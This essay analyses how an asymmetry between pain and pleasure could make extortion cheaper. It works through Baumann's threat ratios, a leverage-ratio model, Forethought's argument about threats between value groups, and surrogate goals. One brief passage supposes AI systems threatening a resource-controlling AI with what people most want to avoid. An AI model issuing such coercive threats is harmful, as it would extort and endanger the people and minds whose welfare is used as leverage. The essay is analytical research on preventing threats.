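Even if a language model's scale of pain and pleasure clearly extended further down than up, the result would be hard to interpret. Language models learn from human writing, which contains vivid descriptions of agony and repeated claims that bliss is beyond words, so the model might only be reproducing how people write about them.

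## What the asymmetry means for the cost of threats

Extortion is a threat to harm someone unless they hand something over. An intensity asymmetry could reduce the resources extortion takes, because a threatener could put more at stake with the same amount. The size of the reduction depends on who would suffer, how much weight the target gives to suffering, and how the target responds to threats.

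### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent extreme suffering in the future, gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own 10,000 dollars and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her 500 dollars. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her 1,000 dollars.

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann describes such a situation with three ratios:

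- The threatener's ratio is what Alice gains if Bob pays, divided by what she loses if she presses the button. Here it is 1,000/500, or 2.
- The target's ratio is what Bob loses by paying, divided by how much more he loses if he refuses and she presses the button. Here it is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- The threat ratio is the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice. Here it is 10,000/500, or 20.

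As a rule of thumb, he expects extortion to work well only if the threatener's ratio is above 1, the target's ratio is below 1 and the threat ratio is above 1. If the button cost Alice $5,000, she would risk five times what she could gain. If she demanded $9,000, Bob would lose almost as much by paying as by refusing. During the Cold War, each side could have done the other enormous harm, but neither could use this to demand money because the other would have struck back.

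Under these conditions, Alice's demand must be more than the button costs her and less than half of what Bob stands to lose. If the button costs 500 dollars, she can demand anything between 500 and 5,000 dollars. If a 50-dollar button does the same harm, the lower limit falls to 50 dollars. A higher threat ratio therefore makes smaller demands worthwhile.

Bob can change the ratios if he has a button too. Suppose his button destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs her 2,500 dollars and him 11,000. The threatener's ratio falls from 2 to 0.4 and the threat ratio from 20 to 4.4, so the threat no longer meets Baumann's conditions.

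### The leverage ratio

Money measures both the harm and the cost in Baumann's example. If the harm is suffering, we need to know how much good would make up for it in the target's eyes. The leverage ratio, *L*, is

*L* = *w* × *d* / *h*

where *d* is the pain that a unit of resources can produce, *h* is the pleasure that a unit can produce, and *w* is the extra weight the target gives to pain. Someone who cares equally about equal amounts of pain and pleasure has a *w* of 1. For the most efficient minds possible, *d*/*h* is the same as *D*/*H*, which Shulman expects to be 1.

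The leverage ratio is similar to Baumann's threat ratio, but it compares two things that matter to the same target. The threat ratio compares a loss to Bob with a loss to Alice, which is hard to do without a common unit such as money.

Suppose a target spends 50 units of resources on good, and a rival spends one unit carrying out a threat against it. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much depends on *L*.

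| Leverage ratio | Units of good needed to make up for the harm | Share of the target's good that the harm cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 200% |

This assumes that the rival uses the same amount of resources on harm whatever the leverage ratio. It might instead choose the smallest threat that works. Suppose it wants 10 units of resources and has to threaten a loss worth 20 to get them. Carrying out the threat would take 20 units at a leverage ratio of 1, two units at 10 and 0.4 units at 50, but the target would lose the same amount each time. In that case, a higher leverage ratio makes more threats worth attempting without making each one worse. Baumann leaves open how large a threat threateners would choose, but he notes that bigger threats take more resources to carry out, so they wouldn't necessarily choose the biggest possible.

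### How evolved minds could raise the ratio

Evolved minds could affect threats in two ways. The people or animals who would suffer may be capable of more pain than pleasure, which raises *d*/*h*. The target of the threat may also have evolved to give suffering extra weight, which raises *w*, or to give in too readily.

Keeping a human alive takes roughly the same resources whatever she feels. So if her worst states are further from neutral than her best, *d*/*h* is probably above 1 for her. This reasoning doesn't apply to all minds, because a stronger feeling might take proportionally more resources in a mind built to produce it.

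The effect also depends on which minds the target cares about. Suppose a unit of resources produces one unit of pleasure or ten of pain in an evolved mind, and 100 units of either in a designed one. A target that cares only about humans and animals faces a *d*/*h* of 10. A target that cares equally about all minds could spend its resources on creating pleasure in designed minds, and its rivals could threaten to create pain in them, so it faces a *d*/*h* of 1 and the asymmetry in evolved minds makes no difference. Computer copies of human brains would be in between, since they would probably keep the human asymmetry but might take far fewer resources to run.

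Only the product of *w* and *d*/*h* affects the leverage ratio, so for the target's side it doesn't matter whether people care more about suffering because it is more intense or because they give it more moral weight. The trade-offs people say they would accept are therefore evidence about the product. Participants in the study by Caviola and colleagues wanted about three happy lives for each miserable one, which suggests a leverage ratio of about 3 for an average person if both kinds of life take the same resources. Multiplying this by a separate estimate of how much stronger pain is would count that difference twice, because the participants' answers already include it.

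At a leverage ratio of 3, carrying out threats would have to use a quarter of all resources to cancel the good that the other three-quarters could do. But Baumann expects threateners to look for whoever is most vulnerable to extortion. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture has an unlimited leverage ratio, so the average ratio matters less than the highest ratio of anyone with resources worth taking.

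In prospect theory, loss aversion doesn't make people give in to threats too readily. Bob must either lose 1,000 dollars for certain or risk losing 10,000, and lambda, the loss-aversion coefficient, multiplies both losses equally, so it can't affect his choice. The curvature of the value function makes him a little more willing to refuse. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, he should refuse if he thinks the chance that Alice will press the button is below about 13 percent, compared with 10 percent if he valued every dollar equally. But if he gives too much weight to small probabilities, he may pay when he shouldn't.

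A better reason to expect people to give in is that they overestimate how much bad events will affect them, so they may give up more to avoid a harm than they would lose by suffering it. But many people feel strongly that nobody should give in to extortion. Baumann suggests that this is because giving in encourages others to try it. Evolved psychology may therefore make people more stubborn as well as more fearful, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

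If designed minds had equal extremes of pain and pleasure, threats to harm them would lose the advantage that comes from a high *d*/*h* but keep the advantage that comes from *w*. A human who gives suffering three times the weight of equal happiness would still face a leverage ratio of 3. A designed target needn't share that weighting, but it could acquire it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2018) imagines an AI system that controls financial resources and infers from people's behaviour what they want. Other AI systems might then threaten it with whatever people most want to avoid. The threatened system would presumably also learn how much more people care about suffering than about happiness.

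### Refusal and credibility

The leverage ratio leaves out whether the target will pay. Suppose Bob gives in with probability *q*, and Alice always presses the button if he refuses. If *C* is what pressing it costs her, a demand of *G* is worth making when

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, and therefore when *q* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

Suppose Alice demands 1,000 dollars from Bob and will press a button that costs her 500 dollars if he refuses. She expects to profit only if his chance of paying is above one in three. If pressing the button costs her 50 dollars, his chance of paying only has to be above one in 21.

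Probably the most worrying effect of cheap harm is that it makes it worth threatening people who will probably refuse, so threateners carry out more of their threats. Suppose Alice threatens 20 people like Bob, and only one of them pays. With the 50-dollar button, she gains 1,000 dollars from the one who pays and spends 950 on harming the other 19, for a profit of 50 dollars. Her victims lose 190,000. With the 500-dollar button, she would need at least seven of the 20 to pay to make a profit.

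Loss aversion doesn't affect Bob, but it could restrain Alice, because she faces both a possible gain and a possible loss. If her lambda were 2, the 500 dollars she could lose would weigh as much as a gain of 1,000, and she would need Bob's chance of paying to be above 50%. Lambda may be close to 1 for small sums, but evolved threateners might be more cautious than designed ones when the sums are large. Baumann hopes that future agents will be vulnerable or risk-averse enough for the prospect of retaliation to deter them.

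If everyone always refused, no threat would be profitable, however easy the harm was to inflict. But a general policy of refusing is hard to maintain. According to Baumann, all the major Western powers signed a commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain have kept to it. He thinks the others may pay because they care less about their international prestige. Each payment also encourages further kidnappings.

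Alice's threat may also not be credible, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her 500 dollars and gains her nothing. She may still press it to protect her reputation, as a member of the mafia might, or because she committed herself in advance. She could also carry out part of the threat to show that she is serious. These methods work poorly if she can carry out the threat only in the distant future, after the conflict is over. Threats are more credible when the harm is cheaper to inflict. If protecting her reputation is worth 100 dollars to Alice, she has reason to press a button that costs 50 dollars, but not one that costs 500.

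It's unclear whether threats would be more common among agents that can predict each other well. If Alice can foresee that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him. But if Bob can foresee that she will certainly carry out the threat, he has a reason to give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution even when both agents can simulate each other perfectly. He mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can commit first and rely on the better predictor to notice.

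If many threateners approach Bob at once, he can't meet all their demands, so refusing becomes more attractive. If a threat would harm something that many powerful agents care about, those agents can retaliate together. Nearly everyone dislikes extreme suffering, so a threat to cause it might provoke more opposition than a threat against something only Bob values. That opposition would be weaker if the victims were minds that few people cared about.

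### Promises of pleasure

In a 2012 comment on Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a reader called Hedonic Treader argued that large amounts of hedonium and dolorium are likely to occur together. If powerful groups want to fill the future with pleasure, rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to create pain. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure and pain, such threats have no purpose, but nobody will create much hedonium either.

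This weakens Shulman's reason for optimism, that even weak benevolence might be enough to make the future good. If dolorium grew in proportion to hedonium, say one unit for every 50, more benevolence wouldn't improve the balance, and the outcome would depend on the leverage ratio. But dolorium wouldn't inevitably grow with hedonium, because a group that wanted to create hedonium and was known never to give in to threats would be a poor target.

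Another commenter asked whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure, and nobody answered. Someone who makes a promise has to use resources to keep it when it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat has to use resources to carry it out when it fails. Suppose a rival wants 10 units of resources from a group that would otherwise use them to create pleasure. To get them by offering only pleasure, the rival has to create at least as much pleasure as the group would have, which takes 10 units if both are equally efficient, so the rival gains nothing. A successful threat may take almost no resources, so threats have an advantage over promises even at a leverage ratio of 1.

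Trade works better if the two sides want different things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, fighting for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning everything, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so fighting is worth an expected 50 to each. They could instead agree to remove most of the suffering animals while keeping the species the ecologists care about most. If that is worth 60 to each side, both do better than if they fought.

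Threats could undermine such a bargain even if nobody carries them out. Suppose the ecologists could credibly threaten to leave the welfarists with 30 if the talks fail. The welfarists would do better to accept an offer of 40, although they could have expected 50 from an ordinary fight. Carrying out a threat could cancel the gains from compromise with very few resources. If using all resources as the welfarists wish is worth 100, using 1 percent of them for harm at a leverage ratio of 10 would reduce the welfarists' total by 10 points, which is all they gained by compromising.

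Trade has other advantages over extortion. People who bargain successfully encourage others to bargain with them, whereas giving in to a threat invites more threats. Threatening people also makes them less willing to trade later. These effects may be why trade is much more common than extortion today, but they depend on people dealing with one another repeatedly. A single struggle over the whole future might give both sides less reason to protect their reputations.

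### Threats between groups with different values

*Convergence and Compromise*, the 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill at Forethought, considers bargains like these on a much larger scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that compromise between groups with different values is the most likely way to reach a future with most of the value it could have, which they call a mostly-great future. They regard threats as one of the main obstacles. They give three reasons why bad things might weigh more than good ones:

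- Some moral views give extra weight to bad things, which corresponds to a high *w*.
- Some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than the good things that would make up for them, which corresponds to a high *d*/*h*.
- On some views, the value of good things has a ceiling, the disvalue of bad things has no floor, and the two count separately.

The last reason applies even if the worst suffering is no more intense than the best pleasure. Suppose a future has 10,000 units of resources, each unit can add or subtract one point of value, and good things can add at most 100 points in total. If threateners spend 100 units on harm, they subtract 100 points, which cancels all the good the other 9,900 units could do. This assumes the limit applies to the good before the harm is subtracted. If the harm is subtracted first, the total is 9,900 − 100 = 9,800 points, far above the limit, so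 the future still gets the full 100. The harm would then matter only if each unit of it counted more than about 98 times as much as a unit of good.

The table shows how likely Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future is under each of the main kinds of moral view, if executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

| How a view values the future | If bad things don't weigh heavily | If bad things weigh heavily |
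|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad offset each other | Likely | Unlikely |
| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Value has no ceiling | Uncertain | Unlikely |

An intensity asymmetry would therefore matter most on views where value has a ceiling and good and bad offset each other. On views where good and bad are counted separately, threats are a serious problem with or without the asymmetry.

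A note in Forethought's essay gives an example in which executed threats use 1 percent of all resources. If good and bad weigh equally, the threats reduce the value of the future by two percentage points, one for the resources used and one for the harm done. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. If a share *s* of resources goes to harm and the rest to the best possible good, the value of the future is (1 − *s*) − *s* × *L*, where *L* is the leverage ratio. This is zero when *s* is 1/(1 + *L*), so harm cancels all the good when it takes up half of resources at a leverage ratio of 1, 9 percent at 10 and 1 percent at 99.

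These figures may understate the danger, because they are for a future in which all the remaining resources go to the best possible good. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill estimates the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at 5 to 10 percent of the best achievable, leaving aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. In a future worth 5 percent of the best, threats that used 1 percent of resources would cancel all of the value at a leverage ratio of 5, and a fifth of it at a ratio of 1.

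The essay also points out that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Most legal systems forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that lawmakers could easily define threats broadly enough to cover everything that might destroy value. They conclude that preventing such threats is worth a great deal of effort, even if it requires some sacrifice.

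The essay acknowledges that very little has been published about threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to share their work. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge the argument. The essay's estimates of how common executed threats would be are also assumptions. The 1 percent in its example is an illustration, and nobody seems to have published a forecast.

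The few public replies don't settle much. One reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether blackmail would still be harmful on balance if there are objective moral truths, since more intelligent people should be better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. But a threatener like Alice may know that Bob's loss is bad and not care. In a later *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that the series of essays left out futures that are bad on balance to keep the argument focused, not because he and MacAskill thought them unimportant or very unlikely. Another reader accepted that threats could destroy most of the value of the future, and concluded that we should aim for reliable improvements instead of the best possible outcome. None of the participants disputed the argument about threats itself.

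### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes giving a possible target an extra goal that doesn't matter, in the hope that threateners will aim at it. Suppose Alice cares about money but cares more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob, who would have threatened to kill her, now threatens to make the sphere. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice is still alive.

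Surrogate goals don't prevent extortion, since Alice should still pay as often as before, but they reduce the damage when she refuses. Bob's leverage ratio is still high because he can easily do something Alice wants to avoid, but carrying out his threat causes no suffering. An intensity asymmetry in the people or animals Alice cares about would then affect how much she pays without changing how much anyone suffers.

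The new goal has to meet several conditions:

- It mustn't interfere with ordinary life. Platinum spheres of that size hardly ever occur by accident, so Alice can usually ignore them. She could also arrange to care about them only when someone uses them as a threat.
- Threateners must not want to combine it with the original threat. If Alice cared about spheres of any size, and more about larger ones, Bob could increase the pressure by threatening a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.
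- Threateners have to believe that the goal is real. If Bob thinks that Alice is pretending, he will threaten her life as before.
- It should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish Alice for adopting it, and the punishment would fall on what she really cares about. If it made them more attractive, she would face more extortion.

Keeping threats equally attractive may be the hardest of these. A cheaper way of mining platinum would make it easier to threaten to build the sphere, but not to threaten Alice's life. Bob may also prefer to threaten her life if her relatives want her to live but each chooses a different surrogate goal, because that threat puts pressure on the whole family at once.

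The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have a reason to change its goals again. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has the same reason to protect that goal from threats as she had to protect her life, so she might adopt another surrogate goal for the sphere or stop caring about it. Baumann replies that she could commit herself to keeping her new goals, for instance by caring about keeping them for their own sake. He adds that an agent that chooses a general policy in advance and sticks to it could treat threats to make the sphere as seriously as it would have treated threats against its life, without changing its goals. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky suggested choosing an event that sometimes happens naturally and is easy to prevent, so that the agent would have an ordinary reason to keep caring about it.

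Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. They consider people who leave negotiations to representatives, and ask which instructions would leave everyone at least as well off as before. Humans can't easily decide to care about platinum spheres, as Baumann's idea requires, but delegation would get around this. Baumann thinks that advanced AI systems could have surrogate goals from the start, and that threateners might be able to verify those goals by simulating the systems. People might therefore protect what they care about by letting such a system negotiate for them, but only if threateners dealt with the system rather than the people themselves.
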